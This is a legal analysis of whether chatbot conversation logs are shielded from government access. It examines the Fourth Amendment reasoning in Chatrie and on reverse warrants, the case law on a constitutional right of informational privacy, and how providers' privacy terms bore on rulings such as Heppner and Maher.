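Gorsuch did not decide whether Location History also counted as "papers." A chat log fits that word more naturally because it consists of writing. Alito answered the property argument by saying that police received a spreadsheet of facts about Chatrie's movements, and that nobody owns facts. That reply is weak when the government demands the text of a conversation, but stronger when it asks only for the names of people who typed something.

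The drawback of Gorsuch's approach is that a company could change the result by rewriting its contract. The Constitution might protect a question typed into one chatbot but not the same question typed into another.

#### The dissents

Alito first argued that the Court should not have decided the case. Google has kept Location History on users' own devices since July 2025, so it can no longer answer warrants like this one. Alito also thought Chatrie had almost no chance of excluding the evidence. Thomas joined only this part of the dissent, so he took no position on whether there had been a search.

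On the merits, Alito imagined a traveler who hires an agency to suggest places to visit and lets it keep a detailed record of the trips for its own business purposes. He wrote that for most of the nineteenth century, the traveler could not have objected under the Fourth Amendment to a grand jury subpoena for that record. The comparison fits a chatbot better than it fits Location History, because the traveler asks the agency for advice and receives it. Under Alito's approach, a chatbot user would probably lose because the user voluntarily gave information to a company that uses it for business.

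Alito also questioned how far the majority's reasoning would extend, citing Amazon purchases, Venmo payments and Google search histories. In his view, these records fall "squarely within the third-party doctrine," yet they can reveal as much as location data. He warned that a warrant requirement "might soon come for all forms of digital surveillance." Of these records, search histories are the most like chat logs, so a user could cite his warning as evidence that the majority's reasoning reaches chat logs too. But no other justice joined this part of the opinion, and courts do not treat dissenters' predictions as law, since dissenters often exaggerate the effects of a decision they oppose.

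Barrett did join the part in which Alito wrote that, even after *Katz*, legislatures had "primary responsibility" for regulating new methods of investigation. This view would leave chat users with the law Congress has already passed on stored messages, the Stored Communications Act, which protects older messages only weakly. Legislatures can write and revise detailed rules, which courts do badly, but Congress has not strengthened that protection in forty years.

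In her own one-paragraph dissent, Barrett accepted *Carpenter* but found no reasonable expectation of privacy in "data about his public movements that he voluntarily disclosed to Google." Chat logs are also voluntarily disclosed to a company, but they record private conversations rather than public movements. Still, Barrett joined Alito's account of *Miller*, under which customers have no reasonable expectation of privacy in records that a company creates through their use of its services, so users can't count on her vote.

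### Searching every user's prompts

Requiring a warrant does not settle whether a reverse warrant is valid. The Fourth Amendment was partly a response to general warrants, which let British officers rummage through homes without naming a suspect or a place. A reverse warrant names neither a suspect nor an account, so courts have had to decide whether it is a modern general warrant.

#### The Fifth Circuit's ban

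The Fifth Circuit's *United States v. Smith* (2024) arose after robbers took mail bags containing $60,706 from a postal driver in Mississippi. Nine months later, investigators still had no suspects, so they obtained a geofence warrant. Google could not search Location History by area and had to check all 592 million accounts using it. The court held that the geofence warrant was a general warrant. EFF quotes the court's conclusion that geofence warrants are "categorically prohibited by the Fourth Amendment." The court still upheld the convictions because the technique was new and the investigators had acted in good faith.

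Judges have applied the Fifth Circuit's ruling to other mass searches. In *United States v. Sealed*, investigators wanted tower dumps, which are records of every phone that connected to particular cell towers, for nine locations. The court refused because of the ruling. In August 2026, a federal judge in Mississippi affirmed a magistrate's refusal to issue tower-dump warrants, citing both the Fifth Circuit and *Chatrie*. *Another Federal Judge Says Cell Tower Dumps Are Unconstitutional* (Cushing, 2026) quotes the magistrate's complaint that the government wanted "an entire haystack because it may contain a needle."

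If a chatbot provider has to check every user's conversations for a particular prompt, the Fifth Circuit's reasoning seems to forbid the search, even if only one account matches. The Sherlock Holmes warrant might therefore be invalid in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, although it sought one person and used a prompt that probably nobody else had sent. That result seems too strict, because when a computer checks an account for one peculiar sentence and finds nothing, the government learns almost nothing about the account's owner. Under a better rule, courts would consider how many people the government is likely to identify and what it would learn about them, but the Fifth Circuit did not adopt such a rule.

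#### People v. Seymour

Colorado's supreme court took a less categorical approach in a case about Google searches. After a suspected arson killed five people, police obtained a warrant for data on users who had searched for the address of the house. Colorado Lawyer's *People v. Seymour* (2023) summarizes the court's main conclusions:

- People have a privacy interest in their search histories under the Colorado Constitution, even when the records show an internet address and no name.
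- They also have a possessory interest in those histories under both the Colorado Constitution and the Fourth Amendment.
- Searching for information involves freedom of expression, so judges must apply the constitutional protections with "scrupulous exactitude."
- The warrant described the place to search and the data to seize with enough particularity.
- The police had acted in good faith, so prosecutors could use the evidence.

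The possessory interest could matter even if a court decides that users have no privacy in what they tell a chatbot. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable seizures as well as searches, and copying a user's log may interfere with the user's control over it. Gorsuch cited *Seymour* for this point in *Chatrie*. The argument about expression is stronger for chatbots than for search engines, since a prompt usually contains more of a person's own thinking.

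The hardest question in the Colorado case is what the police must have probable cause to believe. The government says it is enough that the company's database probably contains evidence of the crime. Opponents say the police need a reason to suspect each person whose records they search. The majority assumed, without deciding, that the opponents were right and that the warrant was therefore defective. Justice Maria Berkenkotter would have decided the point against the police. Law Week Colorado's *Colorado Supreme Court Affirms ‘Reverse-Keyword’ Warrant in People v. Seymour* quotes her view that "there was no probable cause as to any individual Google user." In dissent, Justice Monica Márquez objected to letting police search the histories of "a billion individuals," the Denver Gazette reported.

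The answer matters a great deal for intimate prompts. On the government's theory, police investigating an illegal abortion could use a warrant to make a provider identify everyone in a city who had asked how to end a pregnancy, since one of them might be involved. If the police needed a reason to suspect each person, that warrant would clearly fail, because most users would have done nothing illegal. The Sherlock Holmes warrant could still pass, at least for the account it identified, because investigators had good reason to think whoever sent the prompt was their suspect.

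The law professor Paul Ohm argues that reverse searches probably violate the Fourth Amendment and that the Stored Communications Act probably does not authorize them, according to Stanford CIS (2026), a research center at Stanford Law School. In 2025, OpenAI's policy required a government request to "unambiguously identify the user account(s) at issue." Stanford CIS (2025) asked how the company would apply that rule to a prompt matching several users. A strict reading would give OpenAI a reason to object, but the company can change its policy and must still obey a court.

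### Rulings on chat logs so far

In May 2026, the Congressional Research Service knew of no federal decision on whether users have a reasonable expectation of privacy in chatbot histories, and of no binding decision on reverse warrants for them. No such ruling appears to have followed by early December. The closest is a judge's remark in *United States v. Heppner* (February 2026), quoted in Jones Day's *Federal Court Rules That a Defendant's Communications With Generative AI Are Not* (2026), that users lack "substantial privacy interests" in conversations with a public AI platform. The judge was deciding whether the conversations were confidential for attorney-client privilege, four months before *Chatrie*.

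The Kim case did not settle the matter either. Inner City Press (2026) reported that Kim's lawyers raised privilege and objected that the demand for ChatGPT records was too broad and covered the wrong dates. The government answered that a chatbot offers no reasonable expectation of confidentiality. But the government already had a warrant, so the court did not need to decide whether it needed one.

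Large providers already insist on warrants for content, which is probably much of the reason courts have rarely said whether the Constitution requires one. A test case is more likely to come from a company that accepts less than a warrant, or from a subpoena for conversations old enough to fall within the Stored Communications Act's exception to its warrant requirement.

### What Griswold's concerns add to the search cases

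None of the *Chatrie* opinions cites *Griswold*, but both decisions quote *Boyd*, an 1886 case. Kagan used its phrase "privacies of life" to describe what the Fourth Amendment secures against arbitrary power. She ended with Brandeis's dissent in *Olmstead*, which Brennan had used in *Eisenstadt* to support a right concerning contraception. Her examples of trips that people consider private included visits to an abortion clinic, an AIDS treatment center and a by-the-hour motel.

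The subjects that concerned the Court in *Griswold* already help explain why taking someone's records is a search under the Fourth Amendment. The Fourth Amendment's protection is also broader than *Griswold*'s, because it covers recipes and spreadsheets as well as confessions. A judge therefore doesn't have to separate the intimate passages of a log from the rest before deciding whether the government needs a warrant.

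A victory under the Fourth Amendment would also make *Griswold* harder to use. If taking a chat log is a search, *Graham v. Connor* plainly requires courts to analyze the claim under the Fourth Amendment rather than substantive due process. The Court considered a substantive due process claim in *Lewis* only because the Fourth Amendment didn't cover the police conduct in that case, so *Lewis* would no longer help.

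The Fourth Amendment's protection is also weaker than the right in *Griswold*, because a warrant lets the government read a conversation however intimate it is. In an emergency, the government may not need a warrant. If police get a warrant that later proves invalid, the good-faith exception may still let prosecutors use what the police found, as it did in *United States v. Smith* and *Seymour*.

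Abortion shows the difference most clearly. Under *Griswold*, a state cannot make it a crime for a couple to use contraceptives, so police cannot get a warrant for proof that they did. Since *Dobbs*, a state may make it a crime to perform an abortion. In a state that does, if police have probable cause to think that a woman's conversation with a chatbot contains evidence against the person who performed one, the Fourth Amendment lets them get a warrant to read it.

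## Whether the Constitution protects intimate information from disclosure

A warrant can authorize police to read a chat log, but it usually does not limit what officials do with the log afterward. The Fourth Amendment also does not protect a user if a court decides that obtaining the log was not a search. A constitutional right of informational privacy could fill both gaps by limiting which intimate facts the government may collect and whom it may tell. The Supreme Court has considered claims to this right three times, twice in 1977 and once in 2011. The government won each time, and the Court never decided whether the right exists. Most federal appeals courts have recognized it anyway, in different forms.

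### Whalen v. Roe

In the early 1970s, a New York commission found that state law did little to stop people from using stolen prescriptions or getting the same drug from several doctors. The legislature responded in 1972 by requiring doctors to use an official form for the most dangerous prescription drugs, including opium derivatives, methadone and amphetamines. Each form listed the drug, the dose and the patient's name, address and age, and one copy went to the state health department in Albany. The department recorded about 100,000 of these forms a month on computer tape.

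Patients and doctors challenged the database in a case that reached the U.S. Supreme Court as *Whalen v. Roe* (1977). Two parents testified that they feared the state's file would stigmatize their children, and one child had stopped taking medication because of that fear. An adult patient had started getting medication in another state. The trial court struck down the reporting requirement in language borrowed from *Griswold*. It called the doctor-patient relationship one of the "zones of privacy" and found that the law invaded it with "a needlessly broad sweep."

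The Supreme Court unanimously reversed. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that the Court's privacy cases had involved at least two kinds of interest, one in "avoiding disclosure of personal matters" and the other in making certain important decisions independently. These correspond to informational and decisional privacy, and Stevens cited *Griswold* for both. For the first, he quoted Justice Douglas's statement that the First Amendment has a penumbra that protects privacy from government intrusion. That citation is probably the most direct link between *Griswold* and personal data in any Supreme Court majority opinion.

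#### Why the safeguards saved the law

The patients argued that the database harmed both interests, because fear of exposure made some people avoid drugs they needed. Stevens accepted that this had happened but thought the threat too small to violate the Constitution. The department kept the forms in a vault and destroyed them after five years. It locked up the tapes and ran the computer with no connection to outside terminals. Only 17 employees had access to the files, and anyone who willfully revealed a patient's identity risked a year in prison. Stevens added that patients already disclose such facts to hospitals, insurers and public health agencies. He did not require New York to prove it needed the database.

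These safeguards protected patients from publicity more than from prosecution. The law let officials release a patient's identity under a subpoena or court order in a criminal investigation, and the Court trusted judges to supervise how prosecutors used that information. *Whalen* therefore offers some support to a chatbot user who fears gossip or blackmail, but much less to one who fears that a conversation will become evidence.

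A footnote in *Whalen* also weakens the comparison between intimate records and the membership lists in *NAACP v. Alabama*. The patients had cited that case to claim a right to anonymity. Stevens replied that the case protected people who associate to advance ideas, "not anonymity in the course of medical treatment," and that the NAACP had shown past harm from disclosure while the patients had not. A provider resisting a demand for the names of everyone who asked about contraception would therefore need evidence of harm. It could also argue that asking a question is closer to protected expression than filling a prescription.

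#### The question left open

Stevens acknowledged that large computerized files threaten privacy. He wrote that the government's duty to avoid unwarranted disclosures "arguably has its roots in the Constitution," at least in some circumstances. But the Court did not decide what would happen if officials disclosed personal data without good reason, or if a database lacked comparable security.

Two justices who joined the *Whalen* opinion disagreed about what it meant. Justice Brennan thought broad dissemination of the data would clearly affect constitutional rights and would presumably require a compelling state interest. He also suggested that computerized storage might someday need a constitutional limit. Justice Stewart answered that *Griswold* "does not recognize a general interest in freedom from disclosure of private information." Stewart was right about the holding in *Griswold*, but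 the opinion he joined cited *Griswold* for an interest in avoiding disclosure, and lower courts have argued over that citation ever since.

### A right assumed but never recognized

Four months after *Whalen*, in *Nixon v. Administrator of General Services* (1977), the Court upheld a law that required former President Richard Nixon to hand over his presidential papers and tape recordings for archivists to screen. The Court repeated *Whalen*'s phrase about avoiding disclosure of personal matters. But it rejected Nixon's privacy claim because the law required rules against improper dissemination and the archivists had to return purely private material. The Court relied heavily on Fourth Amendment cases, so the decision is weak evidence for a privacy right separate from the Fourth Amendment.

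The U.S. Supreme Court did not directly address the subject again until *NASA v. Nelson* (2011). Twenty-eight contract employees at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory objected to a new background check. One form asked about treatment or counseling for recent illegal drug use. Another asked landlords and references for any "adverse information" about matters such as an employee's finances or mental stability.

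Justice Alito, writing for six justices, assumed "without deciding" that the Constitution protects a right of the kind mentioned in *Whalen* and *Nixon*. He held that the background check would not violate that right because the questions were reasonable for an employer to ask and the Privacy Act, a federal statute on government records, restricted release of the answers. He also held that the government did not have to show that its questions were necessary.

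A chatbot user could distinguish part of the reasoning in *NASA v. Nelson*, because the government has more freedom as an employer than when it deals with the public. The reasoning about safeguards is harder to distinguish, because if a statute restricted public release of the logs, a court following *Nelson* would probably find the user's interest adequately protected, even if the statute had exceptions.

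Justices Scalia and Thomas agreed with the result but denied that the right exists. Scalia cited *Paul v. Davis* (1976), in which police had told merchants that a man had been arrested for shoplifting, although no court had convicted him. The Court had held that defamation alone does not deprive a person of liberty, and Scalia thought that disclosing private facts could not do so either. He also cited the rule from *Graham v. Connor* that when a specific amendment covers a type of government conduct, courts should apply that amendment rather than due process. Since the Fourth Amendment regulates the collection of information, he argued, courts should not use due process "as putty" to fill its gaps. He called the *Griswold* passage cited in *Whalen* a "deservedly infamous dictum."

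Scalia's argument from *Graham* is strong against a claim about collection but much weaker against a claim about disclosure, because an official who publishes a log the government already holds is not searching or seizing anything. *Paul* is the better authority on disclosure, but defamation is a different injury, because a person can publicly rebut a false accusation but can't make a true secret private again after it is disclosed.

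Shachar and Zubrzycki (2023), in *Informational Privacy After Dobbs*, argue that *Dobbs* left the constitutional right to informational privacy intact, because Alito cited *Whalen* when he distinguished shielding information from making decisions. One citation is weak support, especially since Alito had left the question open in *NASA v. Nelson*. *Dobbs* also required new unwritten rights to have a basis in history, and a right to keep personal facts secret might fail that test. Shachar and Zubrzycki argue more persuasively that losing the right to decide also makes information less safe, because medical records become potential evidence when a state can punish abortion. That gives courts a reason to recognize a right to informational privacy, but it doesn't prove that the Constitution contains one.

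### How the appeals courts divide

Shachar and Zubrzycki count only one federal appeals court that has not affirmed the right. Gilbert, in a law review article that predates *NASA v. Nelson*, identified the D.C. Circuit as the exception. But the courts disagree about which facts the right covers and when the government may override it.

#### The Third Circuit's balancing test

The Third Circuit, which hears appeals from Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, weighs a person's privacy against the government's need for the information. The leading case is its 1980 decision in *United States v. Westinghouse Electric Corporation*. A federal workplace health agency suspected that a chemical at a Westinghouse plant was causing allergic reactions and demanded the full medical files of workers who had been near it. Westinghouse refused to release the files unless the workers consented in writing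 and the agency promised to keep them confidential.

The court held that medical records fall within a zone of privacy and listed seven factors for deciding whether the government may see them. The agency won because its research was important, it stored the data securely, and most of the files contained routine results such as X-rays and blood tests. But workers had consulted the company doctor about personal matters without knowing that the government might read the files. The court therefore required the agency to notify the workers and let them object to the release of particular material.

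This procedure would suit chat logs well, since they also contain both routine and highly sensitive information. The Third Circuit let Westinghouse argue for its workers' privacy, partly because the workers had not received notice of the subpoena and no one else was likely to object. Chatbot users often receive no notice of a request for their logs either, which leaves the provider as the only party likely to object.

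Balancing does not always favor the individual, even when the information is sensitive. In *Doe v. SEPTA* (1995), managers at a transit agency learned from prescription records that an employee had HIV. The Third Circuit ruled for the agency, which had been reviewing its drug costs.

*Sterling v. Borough of Minersville* (2000) is the Third Circuit's most striking decision in favor of an individual. In 1997, police in Minersville, Pennsylvania, found 18-year-old Marcus Wayman and a 17-year-old male friend in a parked car and arrested them for underage drinking. An officer who believed they were gay told Wayman to tell his grandfather that he was gay, and said he would do it if Wayman did not. Wayman killed himself after the police released him.

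Wayman's mother sued, and the Third Circuit let her case against the officers proceed. It held that the Constitution protected Wayman's sexual orientation from disclosure by the police, who had no legitimate reason to reveal it. The threat could violate the right even though the officer never carried it out. By the same reasoning, an investigator who threatened to show a user's spouse a chatbot conversation about an affair would probably violate the right, even if the police had obtained the log with a valid warrant.

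#### The Sixth Circuit's limit

The Sixth Circuit rejected a general balancing test for privacy in *J.P. v. DeSanti* (1981). A trial judge had barred Ohio officials from sharing juvenile court records with 55 government and social agencies. The Sixth Circuit reversed, holding that the constitutional right of privacy covers only interests that are "fundamental" or "implicit in the concept of ordered liberty." The judges criticized *Westinghouse* for building a right on a few remarks in *Whalen*, and noted that no decision recognizing a general right had identified the constitutional provision it came from. They also feared that courts obliged to balance nearly every government action against privacy would give all privacy "only cursory protection."

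This test excludes some harmful disclosures. Hall Approved's *Lambert v. Hartman* describes a woman who sued after a county put her personal data online and exposed her to identity theft. The trial court dismissed her claim because it did not involve a fundamental right, and the Sixth Circuit affirmed in 2008. The Ohio Supreme Court had taken a broader view in 1994, when, according to Stanford CIS, it found a federal constitutional right of privacy in Social Security numbers. The Sixth Circuit also rejected a claim in *Wurzelbacher v. Jones-Kelley* (2012) by "Joe the Plumber," whom Ohio officials had looked up in state databases after he questioned Barack Obama during the 2008 campaign.

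The Sixth Circuit has protected information in cases involving a risk of violence and in cases involving humiliating sexual facts. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Officers have 'fundamental' constitutional right of privacy* (1998) describes a ruling that a city violated undercover officers' rights by releasing their personnel files to a lawyer for defendants in a drug case. In *Bloch v. Ribar* (1998), the court held that a rape victim had a protected interest in keeping a sheriff from revealing intimate details of the crime at a press conference.

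#### Doubts in other circuits

In *American Federation of Government Employees v. HUD* (1997), federal workers challenged questionnaires about matters such as drug use and finances. The D.C. Circuit expressed "grave doubts" that the Constitution protects personal information from disclosure. It did not resolve those doubts because it thought the questionnaires would be lawful even if such a right existed.

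People harmed by a serious disclosure may also be unable to recover damages. Qualified immunity protects officials from personal liability unless they violated a clearly established right. Network for Public Health Law's *Dillard v. Hoyt* describes a case in which officials gave tabloids poorly redacted police reports about sexual abuse. The media then identified the victims, who had been minors at the time and later appeared on a reality television show. In 2020, the Eighth Circuit held that informational privacy was not a clearly established right, so the officials were immune.

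### Rulings on health records in 2025 and 2026

The most important recent disputes concern the Justice Department's demands for hospital records of transgender patients who had received gender-affirming care as minors. In November 2025, Judge Mark Kearney blocked requests to Children's Hospital of Philadelphia for patients' identities and diagnostic details. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In Re* entry explains that Kearney found the subpoena exceeded the department's legal authority and would infringe patients' privacy even if the department had that authority. Becker's Hospital Review's *Federal judge blocks US subpoena for patient records from CHOP* quotes his conclusion that the families' privacy "substantially outweighs" the government's need for names and treatment details.

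The government appealed to the Third Circuit but moved to drop the appeal in May 2026. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the hospital was concerned the department might be trying to move the dispute to Texas, where a judge had just ordered a Rhode Island hospital to comply with a similar subpoena.

In June 2026, Judge Katherine Polk Failla temporarily blocked grand jury subpoenas that prosecutors in Texas had sent to New York hospitals. She called the government's pursuit of the records unconstitutional and accused the Justice Department of turning to criminal investigations because judges had repeatedly rejected its civil demands (Neumeister, 2026, *Judge temporarily blocks subpoenas in criminal probe of transgender care*). Law360's *NY Judge Halts DOJ Bid For Trans Youth Medical Records* reports that she found the investigation did not outweigh the patients' privacy.

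An injunction followed in July, and in August the Second Circuit left it in place while the government appeals. Heyward (2026) notes in *NYC families get reprieve in fight over trans youths' medical records* that the hospitals had already said they would redact patients' identities from any records they turned over. Two of the three appellate judges were Trump appointees, and no judge on the panel publicly dissented (Geidner, 2026).

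That same month, the Ninth Circuit sided with the government in a dispute over a subpoena to QueerDoc, a provider of gender-affirming care. ABC News' *Appeals court sides with Trump in fight over subpoena* (2026) reports the court's view that the administration's goal of ending such care was not improper and could not justify quashing the subpoena. The ruling concerned the government's purpose, so it does not directly contradict the rulings on patients' privacy.

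The Philadelphia and New York rulings protected records of gender-affirming care, although the Supreme Court has never recognized a right to that care and in 2025 upheld a state ban on it for minors. A court that uses balancing can therefore protect information about a treatment even if the Constitution does not protect access to it, which makes the rulings useful for chats about abortion. But these records came from hospitals, and a judge might give less weight to what a person told a chatbot.

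Federal privacy statutes would not help much. HIPAA, the main health privacy law, generally does not cover consumer chatbots, and Shachar and Zubrzycki explain that it has exceptions for law enforcement and court proceedings. A 2024 federal rule narrowed those exceptions for reproductive care, but a federal judge in Texas struck down most of the rule in June 2025.

### A demand for chats about contraception and abortion

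Suppose a state health agency investigating a doctor's license subpoenas a chatbot provider for one patient's entire chat history. In the chats, she asks which contraceptive would suit her and describes an abortion she had two years earlier. Suppose also that a court has decided the demand is not a Fourth Amendment search, because otherwise the Fourth Amendment would govern the collection.

In Pennsylvania, a federal court would apply the *Westinghouse* factors.

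| Factor | The chat log | Favors |
|---|---|---|
| Type of record | A private conversation | User |
| What it contains or might contain | Her health, sex life and perhaps the names of people who helped her | User |
| Harm if others later see it | Harassment, family conflict or trouble at work | User |
| Harm to the relationship that produced it | Users may stop asking such questions, but the provider has no professional duty of secrecy | User, weakly |
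| Safeguards | Depends on state law and the agency's practices | Unclear |
| Need for access | Real for passages about the doctor, slight for the rest | Divided |
| Law or public interest supporting access | A licensing statute and an interest in safe medical care | Agency |

The user would probably defeat the demand for her full history. The agency would have a good chance of winning if it asked only for passages about the doctor, removed her name and kept the passages confidential. *Westinghouse* cites a decision upholding a subpoena for the records of every patient whom a doctor had treated with Laetrile or a similar drug. But a demand for the name of every user who had mentioned an abortion would be closer to the ones that judges blocked in Philadelphia and New York.

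In Tennessee, where the Sixth Circuit's test applies, the user would first have to connect her interest to a fundamental right. *Griswold* helps because it makes contraception such a right, and *J.P. v. DeSanti* includes contraception among the decisions the Constitution protects. She would still have to persuade the court that reading her question affects her freedom to use contraceptives. The passage about her abortion is more dangerous but might receive less protection, since *Dobbs* ended the constitutional right to abortion.

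The outcome would change if the agency obtained the chats lawfully and then published them or sent them to her employer. In the Third Circuit, the agency could not easily explain why the public needed to read them, and under *Sterling* even a threat to release them could be unlawful. In the Sixth Circuit, she could compare the release to the sheriff's press conference in *Bloch*, or show that it exposed her to violence. She would probably have a good claim in either circuit, although disclosure of the contraception question alone might not be humiliating enough to support one in the Sixth.

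Sharing the chats with prosecutors is a closer question. The safeguards in *Whalen* allowed disclosure in criminal investigations, and *DeSanti* allowed officials to circulate sensitive records among dozens of agencies. The user could not rely on informational privacy to keep the chats from prosecutors, particularly in Tennessee.

### The ruling that would settle the question

Only the Supreme Court can settle whether the right exists, and it would need a case that it could not resolve by assuming the right exists and ruling for the government anyway. The best case would involve officials who lawfully obtained an intimate record and then published it for no legitimate reason. The Fourth Amendment would probably not govern the publication, and the government could not point to effective safeguards against disclosure. A ruling for the victim would establish the right nationwide, while a ruling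 that due process does not cover disclosure would end it in every circuit.

The New York hospital case could reach the Court sooner, but it concerns the collection of information, and the justices might decide it on narrower grounds, such as the purpose of the investigation. Even a ruling for the patients might not protect chatbot users unless the Court also held that the right covers facts a person confides to a company instead of a doctor.

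## Whether sharing a conversation with the provider ends its protection

Chatbot users usually accept terms that let the provider read their conversations, train on them and disclose them to others. Prosecutors can argue that someone who accepts these terms can no longer claim privacy against the government. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument about location records in *Chatrie*, but that case did not involve a company that tells users it monitors what they write.

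### What users agree to

OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (May 18, 2026) applies to consumer users of ChatGPT. Some of its terms support a claim of privacy, and others undermine it.

| Subject | What the policy provides | Effect on a privacy claim |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Prompts are "User Content," which users can export and delete | Helps |
| Deletion | OpenAI removes deleted chats within 30 days, unless it needs them longer for security, safety or legal reasons | Mostly helps |
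| Training | OpenAI may train its models on chats unless the user opts out | Hurts, though less for users who opt out |
| Monitoring | OpenAI monitors "any Content submitted or exchanged" to prevent fraud, crime and misuse | Hurts |
| Disclosure | OpenAI may share personal data with authorities if it finds, "in our sole discretion," a violation of its terms or the law | Hurts |

OpenAI revised the policy in September and kept the "sole discretion" wording, according to an automated summary in ConductAtlas' *OpenAI privacy policy*.

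A user who read these terms and OpenAI's warrant policy for government requests could reasonably conclude that police usually need a warrant to demand a conversation, but that OpenAI might report it on its own initiative.

Other providers reserve similar powers. In August 2025, Anthropic began asking consumers whether it could train on their chats, and said it would keep those chats for up to five years if they agreed. Google warned Gemini users that year not to type anything they would not want a human reviewer to see. It kept reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the user deleted them.

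The terms also depend on the type of account. An employer that provides ChatGPT to its staff can read their conversations. OpenAI's consumer policy does not cover data the company processes for business customers. A court that treated the terms as decisive would therefore have to determine which terms applied to each user on each date.

### United States v. Heppner

The best-known ruling on confidentiality came in the case of Bradley Heppner, an executive whom prosecutors accused of defrauding investors in GWG Holdings of more than $150 million. After Heppner received a grand jury subpoena and learned that he was the target of the investigation, he used Anthropic's Claude to write reports on his possible defense. His lawyers had not told him to. In November 2025, FBI agents with a warrant searched his home and seized about 31 documents recording these conversations. Heppner claimed the documents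 were privileged.

In *United States of America v. Bradley Heppner* (2026), Judge Jed Rakoff ruled for the government. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice. Rakoff held that Heppner's conversations with Claude were not privileged because Claude is not a lawyer and the conversations were not confidential. He also found that Heppner had not been seeking legal advice from Claude, though he thought this a closer question. When prosecutors asked Claude whether it could give legal advice, it replied that it was not a lawyer and recommended consulting one.

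Heppner also relied on the work product doctrine, which protects material prepared for litigation. That claim failed because he had created the documents on his own initiative and they did not reflect his lawyers' strategy at the time.

Rakoff relied on Anthropic's privacy policy of February 2025 to conclude that Heppner had no "reasonable expectation of confidentiality." As he described the policy, Anthropic collected prompts and replies, trained Claude on them, and reserved the right to disclose them to third parties, including "governmental regulatory authorities." It could disclose them in connection with a dispute even without a subpoena.

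Lawfare criticizes Judge Rakoff for treating the provider's privacy policy as enough to decide the question. Law firms store privileged documents with cloud companies and keep the privilege if the company takes reasonable steps to protect them. Cahill's *SDNY Judge Finds Criminal Defendant’s Case Strategy Communications with Gen AI Tool*, a law firm's client alert, adds that Rakoff did not consider users who opt out of training. These are fair criticisms of his reasoning on confidentiality, but Heppner would probably have lost his privilege claim anyway because Claude was not his lawyer.

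Rakoff cited a January 2026 ruling in the copyright litigation against OpenAI for his remark that AI users lack "substantial privacy interests" in their conversations. But he quoted only the ruling's description of the chats as voluntarily disclosed and retained in the normal course of business. National Law Review's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026) reports that the judge, Sidney Stein, called the users' interests "sincere" and found that safeguards adequately protected them. Rakoff's version is harsher, so it is weak support for the idea that users have no privacy interest in their chats.

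#### Why losing the privilege does not settle the Fourth Amendment question

Courts interpret privileges narrowly because a privilege can keep relevant evidence out of a trial even when the government has probable cause. The Fourth Amendment covers much more, but it usually only requires the government to get a warrant. For example, a diary or a letter to a friend is not privileged, but police generally need a warrant to take the diary from a desk or open the letter in the mail.

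The agents in Heppner's case had a warrant, which his lawyers did not challenge, and they took the documents from his home rather than from Anthropic. Judge Rakoff therefore had no reason to decide whether the government needs a warrant to get a conversation from a provider.

A comparison that failed in *Heppner* could help a user with a Fourth Amendment claim. Some commentators had compared Claude to an online word processor, and Rakoff replied that using a word processor does not make a document privileged. He was right, but in *Chatrie* five justices gave documents stored online as an example of material that users reasonably regard as their own.

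#### Kim and the civil cases

Richard Kim, who tried to quash the warrant for his ChatGPT records, said he had used AI tools for "case-related research." Suarez and Mieczkowski explain that Judge Lorna Schofield let the warrant stand in June 2026 without deciding whether the search would include privileged material. A privilege claim may therefore not stop the government from obtaining the records, even if it later stops prosecutors from using some of them.

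Some judges have been more protective in civil cases. The Law Reporters' *Judge Blocks Bid to Access ChatGPT Records* (2026) reports that Justice Rhonda Fischer of Nassau County, New York, quashed a subpoena for a ChatGPT user's records, ruling that the logs were legal research and work product. Washington Legal Foundation (2026) contrasts *Heppner* with a federal ruling in Michigan about a self-represented party who used ChatGPT. It also notes that Rakoff did not decide how he would treat nonpublic AI tools, other companies' privacy policies or clients who use AI at their lawyer's direction.

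### Whether a contract can give up privacy against the police

Three Fourth Amendment decisions deal more directly with how a company's terms affect its customers' privacy. All three favor users, but *Warshak* also contains a remark that could hurt them.

#### Warshak's remark on monitoring

The email provider in *Warshak* had reserved a right to access customers' information to operate and protect its service. The Sixth Circuit held that this did not defeat the customer's expectation of privacy. It pointed out that hotel guests keep their privacy even though maids enter their rooms, and that telephone companies could listen to some calls when the Supreme Court protected callers in *Katz*.

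But the court declined to rule out that a contract could make an expectation of privacy unreasonable. It suggested that if a provider said it intended to "audit, inspect, and monitor" emails, that might be enough.

OpenAI's policy comes close to this description, since it tells users that the company monitors their content. A prosecutor in Ohio or Tennessee, where *Warshak* binds federal courts, would quote the two passages together. The user could reply that the remark is dicta, because the provider in *Warshak* had announced no such intention. The hotel comparison also still applies, because guests who know that staff will inspect their rooms for damage have not invited the police to look through their luggage.

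The remark would also have a perverse effect if courts adopted it as a rule. Customers would lose their constitutional protection if a company looked for signs of suicide or planned violence, but keep it if the company ignored those dangers.

#### Byrd and broken rules

In *Byrd v. United States* (2018), Pennsylvania troopers stopped Terrence Byrd in a car a friend had rented. The rental agreement did not list him as a permitted driver. The troopers told him they did not need his consent to search the car, and they found heroin and body armor in the trunk. The Supreme Court unanimously held that driving in breach of the agreement did not by itself defeat his expectation of privacy. Justice Anthony Kennedy observed that rental agreements also forbid things like driving on unpaved roads, and that breaking such rules has little to do with privacy because they mostly determine who pays if something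 goes wrong.

*Byrd* is most useful to people who break a provider's rules, such as an adult who writes sexual stories with a chatbot that forbids them. The provider can close the account, but the breach should not entitle police to read the chats without a warrant. The case is less useful when the user has followed the rules, because the government would then rely on what the user agreed to, and Byrd had not agreed to let anyone search the trunk. The Court also said that a car thief has no reasonable expectation of privacy in a stolen car, so someone using a stolen chatbot account would probably have none either.

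#### Maher and Google's terms

*United States v. Maher* (2024) is closer to a chatbot case. Google reported a file in Ryan Maher's account after its software matched it to a known image of child sexual abuse. New York police then opened the file without a warrant. Google had told users in its terms that it "may" review their content. The Second Circuit held that those terms did not end Maher's expectation of privacy against the government, but it let prosecutors use the evidence because the police had acted in good faith.

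The decision binds federal trial judges in New York, including Rakoff, Stein and Schofield. Rakoff did not mention it in *Heppner*, which is understandable in a case about privilege, but the omission is another reason not to treat *Heppner* as a guide to the Fourth Amendment.

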